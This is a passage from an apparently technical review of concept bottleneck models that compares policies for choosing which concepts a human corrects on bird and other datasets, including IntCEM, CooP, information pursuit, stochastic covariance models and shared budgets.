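On the face task, some of IntCEM's accuracy comes from information outside the concepts. The label combines eight yes-or-no attributes into 256 classes, but only six of the attributes are concepts. Once all six are correct, four classes remain possible, and a model without other information has to guess among them. Plain concept bottleneck models ended up at about 30% accuracy. IntCEM reached 70% only because its vectors carry information about the two missing attributes.

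Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured this kind of leakage by how much each concept's representation reveals about the other concepts. On CUB the score was 45.9% for IntCEM, 42.5% for the ordinary CEM and 21.0% for a jointly trained plain model that uses probabilities. IntCEM had the highest score on four of the five tasks. They suggest that leakage may help IntCEM benefit from corrections, because a correction selects a vector that still contains the leaked information.

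That is convincing for the faces, where the concepts are incomplete, but less clear on CUB, where the concepts nearly determine the species. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) added a penalty that limits how much information the concept representations keep. This lowered IntCEM's leakage scores on CUB in all three settings tested, and the model responded markedly better to corrections. So at least some of the leaked information appears to be unnecessary or harmful.

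Leakage can also make corrections less effective on unusual images. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added noise to images and then corrected every concept. A plain model matched its accuracy on clean images, because f received the same input in both cases. A CEM stayed well below its accuracy on clean images, because the noise still affected its vectors. IntCEM's corrections work the same way, so it probably has the same problem. The paper's proposed remedy splits each vector into a constant part and a part that depends on the image, and shrinks the second part when g is uncertain about the concept.

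Training a model to rely on corrections can also make it vulnerable to wrong ones. IntCEM is given only correct answers in training, and its accuracy dropped sharply after a few deliberately wrong ones. The drop was larger when ψ chose which concepts to ask about, presumably because it chooses those that affect the label most.

### Training time and query time

On CUB, ψ took 2.90 milliseconds to pick a question and CooP took 4.77. Random choice took 2.91, so nearly all of ψ's time is overhead that every policy shares. One pass through the training images took 65 seconds for IntCEM, about 60% longer than the 41 seconds for an ordinary CEM. IntCEM also needed more passes on average (224 against 174), although this number varied a lot between runs. Training therefore took about four hours in total instead of two.

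Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the faster policy can make up for the slower training if people correct the model often. The policy saves 1.87 milliseconds per question, so recovering two hours takes about four million questions, or about two and a half million after subtracting the 45 minutes that tuning CooP can take. Nobody would notice the saving next to the time a person takes to answer. The better reason to accept the longer training is that the model responds better to corrections, and CooP can pick the questions for that model too.

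### Variational information pursuit

Information pursuit selects the question with the largest information gain about the label, given the answers so far. Computing that gain exactly requires a model of how all the answers and labels occur together, which is hard to learn when there are hundreds of questions. In *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) train a network to pick the question directly.

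They use two networks, a querier that picks the next question and a classifier that predicts the label from any set of answers. In each training step, they reveal a random set of answers for a training case, let the querier add one question, and penalise both networks for the classifier's error. To see why this teaches the querier to maximise information gain, write s for the answers so far and q for the next answer. The information that the input x still holds about the label y splits into two parts:

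I(x; y | s) = I(q; y | s) + I(x; y | q, s).

The left side doesn't depend on the question. A question that leaves the classifier with the smallest error minimises the last term, so it must maximise the first term on the right, which is the information gain. The proof assumes an ideal querier and classifier. Chattopadhyay and colleagues train first on random sets of answers, then on sets that the querier has collected, because those are the sets it will receive as input in use.

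On CUB, with 312 attributes as questions, the learned querier scored 0.716 for the area under the curve of accuracy against the number of questions. Information pursuit with a full model scored 0.736, the better of two reinforcement learning methods 0.695, and random choice 0.557. On a digit recognition task, the querier picked a question in 0.11 seconds, compared with 47 seconds using the full model. On synthetic patients with 200 possible diseases, the querier reached 68.1% accuracy after 20 questions, compared with 54.8% for reinforcement learning. But on MuZhi, a set of real online consultations with only about 500 training cases, it reached 70.6%, compared with 71.8% for reinforcement learning.

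Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning struggles because the reward for a correct prediction comes only after many questions, while their querier gets feedback on every one. But reinforcement learning did slightly better when Nahiduzzaman and colleagues later ran both on the same concept predictions as ReCAP. It averaged 83.1% accuracy with 5.9 concepts, compared with 82.8% and 7.2 for the variational querier. Information pursuit with a full model, ReCAP's strongest competitor, was slightly more accurate than both and used fewer concepts. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues argue that a network trained to pick questions makes its own errors, and that scoring every candidate avoids them. The results fit that explanation, but the differences in accuracy are small and one of the datasets has only 200 images.

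None of this directly shows how well the querier would choose corrections. Like ReCAP, the querier doesn't use g's probabilities, so its first question is the same for every case. On CUB, it first asks about bill shape, even if g has already predicted that with near certainty.

### Newer learned policies

*IP-CRR* (2025) uses the variational version of information pursuit to classify chest radiology reports. Of two variants published in 2026, one excludes concepts whose predictions are uncertain and the other makes the querier less likely to pick them. In Nahiduzzaman and colleagues' comparison, they averaged 84.2% and 84.6%, slightly above the original. Choosing concepts for human correction would require the opposite preference, since a person's answer is most useful where the machine is unsure.

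Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, learn a simpler copy of f instead of a separate policy. The copy consists of decision trees, which show how combinations of yes-or-no concepts contribute to the label, and these contributions guide the choice of corrections. They report that when only a few corrections are possible, the ones chosen this way improve accuracy considerably on four datasets. Looking at combinations could help with concepts that matter only in pairs, which scores for single concepts miss.

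A policy can also learn whether to ask a human at all. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) gives the predictor for each concept an extra output that means "leave this to the human". If the model keeps its own prediction, the loss is 1 when that prediction is wrong. If it hands the concept over, the loss is λ, plus 1 when the human is wrong. The best rule is therefore to ask when the human's chance of being right, minus λ, is higher than the model's. If λ is too low, the model can hand over everything. On synthetic data this happened when λ was below 0.05, and the human then supplied every final label as well.

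Unlike IntCEM and CooP, this rule allows for human mistakes, but it selects each concept by its own error and ignores the effect on the label. Suppose a person is right about 75% of the time on each of the toy bird's concepts, and λ is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.65. The model's chance of being right is 0.55 for the bill, 0.70 for the wing and 0.95 for the belly, so the rule selects only the bill, and the label stays wrong whatever the person answers.

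## Related concepts and budgets shared between cases

The scores described so far mostly treat each concept and each case separately. But one answer can determine the values of several concepts, and a person correcting many images can spend more time on some than on others. Both facts affect which question is best to ask next.

### Correcting a whole group at once

CUB's 112 concepts fall into 28 groups of about four, and someone who picks "brown" from a list of wing colours sets every concept in a group at once. Shin and colleagues rank the groups by the average score of their concepts. Halving the label error then meant correcting 11 of the 28 groups (39%) when they were chosen at random and 7 (25%) when they were chosen by uncertainty. When concepts were corrected one at a time, the figures were 43 (38%) and 12 (11%) of the 112 concepts. Grouping therefore removes much of the advantage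 of an informed choice, and choosing by gradient contribution no longer beat random choice.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a group combines an uncertain concept with others that the concept predictor g already predicts correctly. Shin and colleagues suspect that averaging also hides useful differences between groups. Suppose g assigns a probability of 0.5 each to brown and black wings and zero to four other colours. Two of the six entropies are 1 bit and four are zero, so the average is 0.33 bits. Bill length has two options, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and both have an entropy of 0.47 bits. The policy therefore selects bill length first, although wing colour is much more uncertain. Each additional option with a probability of zero lowers a group's average further.

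A better score treats the group as one question with several possible answers, as CooP does. The entropy of the answer is then 1 bit for wing colour and 0.47 for bill length. This only works if the probabilities in a group add up to 1, which they may not do when the model predicts every option as a separate yes-or-no concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a model of this kind on toy data with four classes of unequal size. The model often gave several classes a probability near 1 at once and predicted the most common class too often. A single output that divides the probability among the options would avoid this, but it assumes that only one option can be true, and a wing can be both brown and black.

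Shin and colleagues found that, for the same number of corrected values, correcting single concepts generally reduced the error more than correcting groups, except when the choice was random. They suggest that values from the same group give the model less information than values from different groups. But the number of values is a poor measure of a person's time. At 0.7 seconds per value, the roughly 28 values in seven groups take about 20 seconds, while 12 single concepts would take about 8. However, the 0.7 seconds comes from people who answered whole groups at once. If a separate yes-or-no question takes more than about 1.6 seconds, correcting the seven groups is faster.

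Many experiments, including those in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, still correct concepts in groups. "Ten corrections" on CUB can therefore mean ten concept values in one paper and about forty in another.

### Letting one answer update other concepts

In the plain model, learning that a bird has a yellow breast doesn't change g's probability for a yellow crown, although the two often occur together. Vandenhirtz and colleagues built the stochastic concept bottleneck model to use such links. It predicts a joint normal distribution over the concepts' logits, with a mean for each concept and a covariance for each pair, which measures how strongly the two logits vary together. When a human answers a question about concept i, the model enters a new logit for i and updates every other concept j by the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution:

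new mean of j = old mean of j + (covariance of i and j ÷ variance of i) × (logit entered for i − old mean of i).

The variance of j also falls, by the squared covariance divided by the variance of i.

For example, suppose the mean logits are 0 for a yellow breast, 0.2 for a yellow crown and 0.85 for a hooked bill. All three variances are 1, the covariance of breast and crown is 0.9, and the bill's covariance with each is 0. If the human says the breast is yellow, the model raises the breast's logit from 0 to 2.58, for reasons explained below. The crown's mean rises to 0.2 + 0.9 × 2.58 = 2.52, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.19. The table shows the mean logits as probabilities, with the entropy in bits in brackets.

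| Concept | Before the question | After "yes" to yellow breast | After "no" to yellow breast |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow breast | 0.50 (1.00) | answered | answered |
| yellow crown | 0.55 (0.99) | 0.93 (0.38) | 0.11 (0.49) |
| hooked bill | 0.70 (0.88) | 0.70 (0.88) | 0.70 (0.88) |

In a plain model, the uncertainty score would select the breast, then the crown, then the bill. Here it selects the bill second, because either answer about the breast makes the crown fairly certain. If the bird has no yellow on it, the answer about the breast also corrects the crown from a probable "yes" to a probable "no", without anyone having to check it.

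The result depends on which logit represents the human's answer. The original concept bottleneck paper uses the 95th percentile of the training logits for a "yes". If this is 3.0 and g had predicted 3.5 for the breast, the human's "yes" would lower the breast's logit by 0.5 and the crown's by 0.45. Confirming that the breast is yellow would then make a yellow crown less likely. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the logit that makes the human's answer most probable, while requiring it to move in the direction of the answer and stay within the 99% confidence region of the model's prediction. For a single concept with a variance of 1, this allows a move of up to 2.58.

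The model can use the same covariances for every image or predict them for each one. Predicting them for each image worked better on real photographs, but using the same ones throughout worked slightly better on synthetic data, where the true covariances never changed. An earlier design by Havasi and colleagues captured links by predicting each concept from those before it, but it took 15 times as long as a plain model to process the test images. The stochastic model took no longer than the plain one, and it improved faster over the first few corrections.

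### Adding the links to a trained model

Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add these covariances to an existing model. They freeze the model, keep g's predictions as the means, and train only a small module that predicts the covariances. On CUB this took about 12 minutes, compared with over two hours to train a stochastic model from scratch. Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly, which could matter in a hospital where a regulator has approved the original model.

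Corrections were more effective with the module than in the plain model. But the model trained from scratch improved faster over the first few corrections, which are the ones people are most likely to make. A version of the module trained on images with a random 20% of the concepts corrected overtook the from-scratch model in label accuracy after about 20 corrections, but training it took almost four hours.

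Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a small neural network instead of a normal distribution. The network takes the human's answers and g's predictions for the remaining concepts, and outputs new predictions for all concepts. The human's answers then overwrite the network's outputs for the answered concepts. To train the network, they simulate a series of corrections on each training image and penalise the error in the concept predictions at every step. Training needs no data beyond what the original model used.

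On CUB, correcting all 28 groups gave an accuracy of 93.9%, which the model reached after about 16 groups with realignment and about 24 without it. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs with 85 attributes, realignment cut the number of corrections needed for 98% accuracy from 19 to 12. These reductions are a little over a third. Singhi and colleagues also report a reduction of more than 70%, but this is for lowering the concept error on AwA2 to a tenth of its starting value, which took about 16 corrections instead of more than 60. Many of the extra improvements in the concepts evidently had little effect on the label.

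On CUB, how the label predictor f was trained mattered more than realignment. For a sequentially trained model, whose f learned from g's outputs, realignment raised the area under the accuracy curve from 2,461 to 2,511. An independently trained model reached 2,653 without realignment and 2,678 with it.

Realigned predictions also have to be used to choose the questions. Singhi and colleagues compared two versions that both passed realigned concepts to f. One computed the uncertainty score from g's original predictions, so the order of questions never changed. The other used the realigned predictions after each answer and gave a much larger improvement. With a fixed order, the human would still be asked about the yellow crown after the answer about the breast had made that question unnecessary.

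Links between concepts are probably stronger on CUB than in real use. Every bird of a species has the same recorded concept values, so a few answers narrow down the species and with it nearly all the other concepts. Links also spread mistakes, so a wrong answer about the breast would distort predictions about the crown. Vandenhirtz and colleagues leave uncertain human answers to future work.

### Whether informed choice still matters

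If one answer updates many concepts, the choice of question might matter less. All three methods have been compared under random choice and the uncertainty score, but only Hoffmann and colleagues give figures for how the gap changes. The table shows the area under the correction curve for label accuracy on CUB, scaled to a maximum of 100, when a correction sets the concept's probability to exactly or nearly 0 or 1.

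| Model | Random choice | Uncertainty score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.27 | 95.51 | 6.24 |
| Stochastic, shared covariances | 90.85 | 96.71 | 5.86 |
| Stochastic, covariances for each image | 92.34 | 96.46 | 4.12 |
| Post-hoc, shared covariances | 90.81 | 96.80 | 5.99 |
| Post-hoc, covariances for each image | 91.29 | 96.65 | 5.36 |
| Post-hoc, shared, trained with corrections | 88.46 | 97.08 | 8.62 |

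The gap between random choice and the uncertainty score narrows by a third in the stochastic model with covariances for each image, and by much less in the other models trained without corrections. This is partly a ceiling effect, because the uncertainty score has less room to improve. In the plain model, random choice falls 2.4 times as far short of 100 as the uncertainty score does. The ratio is 2.2 for the stochastic model with covariances for each image and 2.8 for the one with shared covariances, so the relative advantage of informed choice hardly changes.

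The gap is larger in the last row, where the model has the best result with the uncertainty score and the worst with random choice. This is surprising because the model was trained with random corrections. Singhi and colleagues found that a realignment network works best when people choose questions the same way in use as in training. With random questions, a network trained on random corrections clearly beat one trained on the most uncertain concepts. Hoffmann and colleagues' result doesn't fit that pattern, but they tested only one dataset.

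The other comparisons also favour informed choice. Vandenhirtz and colleagues describe a "big gap" between the two policies for their model on CUB, and Singhi and colleagues found the uncertainty score better on birds, animals and faces. Almudévar and colleagues independently tested the stochastic model under both policies. It responded better to corrections than the plain model, whose error sometimes rose when they corrected several concepts. On AwA2, though, all the models performed almost the same. These conclusions held under both policies.

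None of these tests used a policy that accounts for what an answer reveals about other concepts. In the yellow-bird example, asking about the breast removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the breast and, on average, about 0.55 bits about the crown. If the hooked bill also had a probability of 0.50, the uncertainty score would rank the two equally, even though asking about the breast removes more uncertainty in total. The expected-change score would account for the links between concepts if the model updated all the concepts for each possible answer before running f. This seems like the natural policy for these models, and it should increase the advantage over random choice if the estimated links are accurate.

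### One budget for a batch of cases

With a budget of three questions per photograph, a person answers three questions about each image, whether g predicted every concept correctly or made six mistakes. Shin and colleagues compared this with a budget shared across a batch, where the policy ranks the concepts of all the images in one list. On CUB, with the same average number of corrections per image, the shared budget did at least as well as equal budgets for every score they tested. It did better with the uncertainty score, and the same was true when they corrected whole groups of concepts.

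A shared budget requires all the images to be available at once, as when a radiologist works through a day's scans. If patients arrive one at a time, a clinic could use past cases to set a minimum score and ask only the questions that score above it. This would control the average number of questions, but not the number on any particular day.

Sharing a budget also worsens a weakness of the uncertainty score. A blurred photograph can have dozens of uncertain concepts and take up most of the batch's questions, even if the model already predicts the right species or the person can't make out the bird. With equal budgets, that photograph could waste only its own share. A score for shared budgets should therefore account for whether the answers are likely to affect the label.

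### Choosing the case and the concept together

*Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) uses human answers only where the model would otherwise decline to give a label. For a yes-or-no label, the model abstains when the predicted probability lies between τ and 1 − τ. If the probabilities are calibrated, the labels it gives are right at least 1 − τ of the time. The corrections are meant to raise coverage, the share of cases that receive a label.

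Their model also runs f on every combination of yes-or-no concept values and averages the outputs, weighted by the probability of each combination, whereas the plain model passes g's probabilities straight to f. For the toy bird from earlier sections, which has eight combinations, the average chance of species A is 0.64, compared with 0.68 in the plain model. With many concepts, the model can average over a random sample of combinations instead.

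With τ = 0.2, the model abstains on the toy bird because 0.64 lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If the human says the wing is plain, the chance of A drops to 0.13, and if they say it is barred, it rises to 0.86. Either answer is enough for the model to give a label. To find such questions, Joren and colleagues score each concept by how much the label probability is expected to vary once the answer is known:

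gain = p(1 − p) × (label probability if the concept is 1 − label probability if it is 0)².

The wing scores 0.114, the belly 0.010 and the bill 0.0001. The algorithm then fills a list of questions for the whole batch:

1. Compute the gain for every concept in every case on which the model abstained.
2. Add the case and concept with the highest gain to the list.
3. Subtract the cost of that question from the budget.
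4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget is overspent or no questions remain.

The gains use only g's original probabilities, so the list is complete before the reviewer starts. This is convenient for a reviewer who works offline, but earlier answers will make some later questions unnecessary. For example, the toy bird's belly could still be on the list after the answer about the wing had settled the label. The time a question takes affects where the list ends but not its order, so a slow question ranks as high as a quick one with the same gain.

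A high gain also doesn't guarantee a label. Suppose one question would move a case from 0.50 to 0.25 or 0.75, and another would move a different case from 0.78 to 0.70 or 0.86, with equal chances in each case. The first question has about ten times the gain, but with τ = 0.2 the model would still abstain after either answer. The second would produce a label half the time. The first is worth asking only if the budget allows a follow-up question.

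Joren and colleagues tested the algorithm on two bird tasks from CUB (identifying warblers and identifying flycatchers) and two skin tasks, with 17 concepts describing features such as streaks and dots. The table shows coverage at τ = 0.1 with a 20% budget for human checks.

| Task | Averaged f, no corrections | Plain f, random corrections | Averaged f, corrections by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler | 87.3% | 89.3% | 100% |
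| Flycatcher | 36.5% | 46.2% | 100% |
| Melanoma | 14.3% | 8.6% | 72.9% |
| Skin cancer | 36.6% | 15.9% | 39.0% |

The last two columns differ in both the label predictor and the choice of questions, so comparing them overstates the effect of the policy. Joren and colleagues measured the two effects separately for flycatchers at τ = 0.05. With random corrections, replacing the plain f with the averaged one raised coverage by 17 percentage points, from 46.2% to 63.5%. Choosing corrections by gain instead of at random added another 21 points, bringing coverage to 84.6%.

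The test sets appear to be small. All the flycatcher percentages are multiples of 1/52, which suggests 52 photographs, so the policy's 21 points would be 11 birds. At the same threshold, coverage fell from 100% with a budget of 10% to 84.6% with a budget of 20%. Extra answers can move a settled case back into the uncertain range, but this drop also shows how unstable the figures are. The results are good evidence that targeted questions help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

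Coverage also doesn't measure how much work people did. *Measuring What Matters* accounts for this by defining the work saved as coverage minus the average share of each case's concepts that a human checks. If the model labels 40% of cases and people check 10% of the concepts on average, the work saved is 30%. The paper's policy for cases on which the model abstains also addresses two weaknesses of Joren and colleagues' algorithm by dividing the expected benefit by the cost and recomputing the scores after each answer.

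Neither method has a person check cases where the model is confidently wrong. If g had given the toy bird's wing a probability of 0.97, the averaged chance of A would be 0.84. With τ = 0.2, the model would label the bird A, and nobody would check it. An equal budget for every case would include at least one question about that bird.

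## How much each policy recovers on bird images

Nearly every policy described so far has a published result on CUB, but the results are hard to compare. Some experiments count corrections by single concept and others by whole attribute group, and the models' starting accuracies differ widely. Before any correction, Koh and colleagues' independent model classified 76.0% of the photographs correctly, while the same kind of model trained by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues with a different image network got 60.3%. Corrections can add at most 24 percentage points to the first model and about 40 to the second, so a larger gain may only reflect a lower starting accuracy.

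### Random choice and the uncertainty score

For single concepts, the clearest figures come from Shin and colleagues, who used a plain model. Halving the error took 43 corrections with random choice and 12 with the uncertainty score. After 20 corrections, random choice had reduced the error by less than 4% and the uncertainty score by more than 16%. These must be percentage points, because a policy that halves the error in 12 corrections can't have removed only about a sixth of it after 20.

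Choosing concepts at random is slow because most concepts are already right. On a photograph with four wrong concepts, a person who checks 20 concepts at random finds 0.7 of the wrong ones on average.

According to the abstract, an informed policy can reduce the error "more than ten times" compared with random choice, but the figures for 20 corrections show a smaller advantage. If the model starts near the 24% error of Koh and colleagues' independent model, random choice leaves more than 20% error and the uncertainty score leaves less than 8%. The uncertainty score then removes at least four times as much error as random choice, which leaves at least two and a half times as much behind. A tenfold ratio is more likely after more corrections, when the uncertainty score leaves almost no error and a small difference in percentage points makes a large ratio.

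### CooP, the fixed order and reinforcement learning

Chauhan and colleagues asked about whole attribute groups, so five questions revealed about 20 concept values. On CUB, the greedy oracle did best, quickly approaching 100% accuracy. CooP came second, followed by the greedy fixed order and then random choice. The reinforcement learning policy started low but rose rapidly, so its rank changed as more questions were asked. These results are for an independently trained model, and a jointly trained one gave similar results.

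The size of CooP's lead is less clear because the paper gives two figures. Asking five questions improves performance by 5–10% over competitive baselines according to the abstract, and by 20–25% over any fixed order according to the results section.

On CUB, the 20–25% figure may be the gain over the model without corrections. It can't be a lead in percentage points over the fixed order. Chauhan and colleagues followed Koh and colleagues' set-up, so their model probably started at about 76%. Even if the fixed order had gained nothing, CooP would need about 96% accuracy after five questions to lead by 20 points. It would actually need more, because the fixed order did better than random choice, which itself improves on the starting accuracy.

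Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' results also support the smaller figure. They ran CooP and a fixed order on two other models. After seven groups, CooP led the fixed order by 3.1 points on one model and 5.2 on the other, and led random choice by 5.0 and 6.2 points.

### The policies side by side

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each policy adds. The embedding model is the ordinary CEM that IntCEM builds on. Seven groups contain about 28 concept values. The plain model's starting accuracy is an estimate based on Koh and colleagues' independent model.

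| Policy | Plain model, 20 single concepts (Shin and colleagues) | Embedding model, 7 groups (Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues) | IntCEM, 7 groups (Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy before corrections* | *about 76%* | *79.0%* | *78.0%* |
| Random choice | under 4 | 5.1 | 10.5 |
| Fixed order, by concept error rate | – | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| Fixed order, by gain in label accuracy | – | 7.0 | 11.4 |
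| Uncertainty score | over 16 | 9.6 | 15.3 |
| CooP | – | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Learned policy | – | – | 16.1 |
| Greedy oracle | – | 16.3 | 21.7 |

The uncertainty score accounts for most of CooP's advantage over random choice. Adding the influence term gains another 0.5 points on the embedding model, which is less than the variation between training runs, and 1.3 points on IntCEM, which is more than that variation. After 14 groups, the uncertainty score alone reaches 93.7% on the embedding model and CooP reaches 93.6%, while on IntCEM CooP is 0.8 points ahead. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues didn't test the expected-change score, so these results provide little evidence about it.

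Adapting the questions to the photograph matters more than finding a good fixed order. On the embedding model, the better fixed order beats random choice by 1.9 points, and the uncertainty score beats that fixed order by another 2.6. On IntCEM, these gains are 0.9 and 3.9 points.

CooP, the best practical policy, closes 45% of the gap between random choice and the oracle on the embedding model and 55% on IntCEM. No practical policy could close the whole gap.

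The uncertainty score's advantage over random choice looks much larger in Shin and colleagues' column than in the other two. One reason is the unit of correction, since correcting whole groups of concepts narrows the gap between policies. The models also differ, so the columns don't show how much each factor contributes.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated the comparison on a version of CUB with only 22 concepts in seven groups. Correcting a quarter of the groups raised the embedding model's accuracy by 2.3 points with random choice, 4.9 with the uncertainty score, 5.3 with CooP and 10.3 with the oracle. These four policies rank the same as on the full dataset. The two fixed orders swap places, with the one based on concept errors slightly ahead, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

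### The same random questions on different models

The model can matter as much as the policy. The next table, also from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, shows label accuracy in percent when the human corrects randomly chosen groups.

| Model | No corrections | 7 groups | 14 groups | All 28 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, independent | 60.3 | 80.0 | 92.2 | 99.0 |
| Plain, sequential | 53.4 | 65.4 | 74.2 | 82.8 |
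| Plain, joint, f takes probabilities | 75.0 | 83.2 | 92.3 | 96.4 |
| Plain, joint, f takes logits | 78.2 | 81.8 | 86.4 | 95.0 |
| Embedding model | 79.0 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 96.8 |
| IntCEM | 78.0 | 88.5 | 96.1 | 99.9 |

Correcting seven random concept groups raises the independent model's accuracy by 19.7 points, more than IntCEM gains from correcting seven groups chosen by CooP. The independent model still ends up almost 15 points less accurate because it started so low. The share of the initial error that corrections remove is therefore a fairer measure than the gain in points. Correcting seven random groups removes about half of the error in both the independent model and IntCEM, but only a quarter in the ordinary embedding model.

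An embedding model reaches 84.1% accuracy after a human corrects seven concept groups chosen at random. Choosing the groups with CooP instead would raise accuracy to 89.1%. Switching to IntCEM and still choosing at random would raise it to 88.5%, and making both changes would raise it to 94.7%.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also report that IntCEM with random questions can outperform an ordinary embedding model with the oracle's questions. This is true only when the human corrects more than half of the groups. After seven groups, IntCEM reaches 88.5% and the embedding model 95.3%. After 14 groups the figures are 96.1% and 96.9%, and after 21 they are 99.0% and 97.0%.

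The crossover is due more to the embedding model's ceiling than to the value of random questions. The embedding model reaches only 96.8% with every concept corrected, and the oracle gets it to that level by the halfway point. IntCEM can still improve to 99.9%, so it will eventually pass the embedding model whatever the order of questions.

They add that IntCEM with its best policy passes the embedding model's oracle after very few corrections. After seven groups were corrected, it hadn't clearly done so. IntCEM with CooP reached 94.7%, slightly below the oracle's 95.3%, although the oracle's result varied by 1.8 points between training runs. After 14 groups, IntCEM led by 99.3% to 96.9%.

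### Newer models

Hoffmann and colleagues compared random choice with the uncertainty score again in 2025, correcting single concepts in a plain model that started at 67.4% accuracy. Accuracy averaged over the correction curve was 89.3% with random choice and 95.5% with the uncertainty score. If the error halved at regular intervals, these averages would correspond to a halving about every 27 corrections with random choice and about every 11 with the uncertainty score. In Shin and colleagues' study, the first halving took 43 and 12 corrections respectively. The uncertainty score therefore performs about equally well in both studies, while random choice does better in the newer one. The comparison is only approximate because the error doesn't fall so regularly in practice.

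The value a concept is set to after a human answer can matter as much as the choice of concept. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on a version of their post-hoc stochastic model trained with corrections that set a concept's probability to almost exactly 0 or 1. With the uncertainty score, its average accuracy was 97.1% when corrections at test time took the same form, but 90.4% when they used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the model's own predictions. This 6.7-point drop is slightly larger than the gap between random choice and the uncertainty score in the plain model. The plain model's accuracy hardly changed between the two kinds of correction.

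Penaloza and colleagues compared two kinds of model on CUB, using the uncertainty score to choose which concepts to correct. One kind was trained with their new loss. The other, a probabilistic concept bottleneck model, represents each concept by a distribution and takes its uncertainty from the spread. The models trained with the new loss did better after corrections, although the probabilistic model was designed to estimate uncertainty. All the models followed the same kind of policy, so the result concerns training more than the choice of concepts to correct.

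Correcting concepts can make some models less accurate. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, models trained with a penalty on surplus information became more accurate with each additional group corrected. Jointly trained models without the penalty dipped markedly in the middle of the sequence, so a person who stopped halfway could have done better by stopping earlier. The paper attributes the dips to leakage. The joint models in the table above show no dip at 7, 14 or 28 groups, so the problem depends on other training details, not just joint training.

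Corrections seem more likely to do harm when the set of concepts is incomplete. When Almudévar and colleagues kept only 12 randomly chosen attribute groups as concepts, an ordinary model that started at 77.6% accuracy could get worse as the number of corrections grew, whether they chose concepts at random or by lowest confidence. Random corrections steadily improved Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' joint model with logits when it had all 112 concepts. With 22 concepts, correcting about half of the groups lowered its accuracy from 68.4% to 56.3%, although the results varied widely between training runs. When the concepts don't determine the species, f is more likely to rely on leaked information, which corrections destroy.

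Almudévar and colleagues' remedy is a training penalty that discourages each concept's internal value from encoding anything else. At low and medium strength, it gave the best results after corrections across their datasets, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. At high strength, accuracy on CUB before any correction fell to 73.5%.

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most negative result. It tested random choice, the uncertainty score, gradient contribution and largest true concept error first on three models built from pretrained networks. Corrections improved the paper's own model, SL-CBM, which learns to tie each concept to a region of the image, but made PCBM and CSS less accurate. Before correction, accuracy was 60.9% for SL-CBM, 58.9% for PCBM and 51.2% for CSS.

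Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that corrections can do harm when a model hasn't learned its concepts faithfully. The concept scores fit this explanation, at 84% for SL-CBM, 69% for PCBM and 59% for CSS. The scale of the concept values may also contribute. PCBM computes a concept's value by comparing the image with a direction in the network's internal space, and the result isn't a probability. Replacing it with 1 might give f a value far from any it received in training. The uncertainty score would also be unreliable, because a value of 0.5 wouldn't indicate doubt. In either case, choosing different concepts to correct can't fix the label predictor's wrong response to corrections.

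### Class-typical answers

Much of what researchers know about selection policies depends on one dataset, CUB. *Measuring What Matters* counted the datasets in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and found CUB in 72. The next most common, the animal photographs of AwA2, appeared in 22. The survey flags four problems with CUB: noisy annotations, missing annotations, subjective concepts and no well-defined use, by which it means that nothing clear is at stake when someone corrects a bird's attributes. Of the ten most common datasets, only CUB and a set of restaurant reviews have all four problems.

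Chauhan and colleagues suggest that people who can't name a species but can describe a beak could help the model, much as in the older twenty-questions system. The standard experiments don't test this, because the simulated person doesn't describe the bird in the photograph.

Majority voting gives every bird of a species the same concept values, so each species has a fixed code of 112 yes-or-no values. The label predictor f learns to match codes to species, and each simulated answer reveals one value of the code.

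Eight questions could identify one of 200 species without a photograph if each answer ruled out half of the remaining species. Most attributes are less informative, because on average a concept is present in only about 20% of cases. If every concept had exactly that frequency, identifying the species would take at least about 11 questions on average. The uncertainty score needs 12 to halve the error, which isn't remarkable given how informative the answers are.

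Shin and colleagues also tested the policies without majority voting. They trained new models on the original marks for each photograph, with a more flexible f, and took the corrections from the same marks. Corrections chosen at random or by the uncertainty score did not reduce the error and tended to increase it. Even correcting the concepts with the largest true error first, which requires knowing the answers in advance, helped less than it did with majority voting, and the error began to rise after about ten corrections. The advantage of 12 corrections over 43 therefore depends on majority voting.

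Shin and colleagues attribute the failure to variation within a species, and their synthetic data support this. When they randomly changed concept values within a class, the error was higher both before and after corrections. Mistakes by the crowdworkers probably contribute too. A careful birdwatcher would make fewer, so the test may underestimate how much expert corrections would help. The twenty-questions system got useful information from crowdworkers' answers, but it allowed for mistakes in them.

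Better annotators wouldn't solve the whole problem, because an accurate correction can also cause a wrong prediction. Most photographs of black terns in CUB show black underparts, but some show white ones. With majority voting, f learns that a black tern has black underparts. If g predicts black for a black tern with white underparts, the model can still predict the species correctly. A person who truthfully changes the value to white can make the species prediction wrong. The simulated person would give the value as black, which is false for that bird but helps the model.

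Shin and colleagues also consider this a fairness problem. In a model that predicts people's occupations from photographs and includes race as a concept, majority voting could mean that an Asian physician gets the right label only if the model records the person as white.

### Parts that nobody can see

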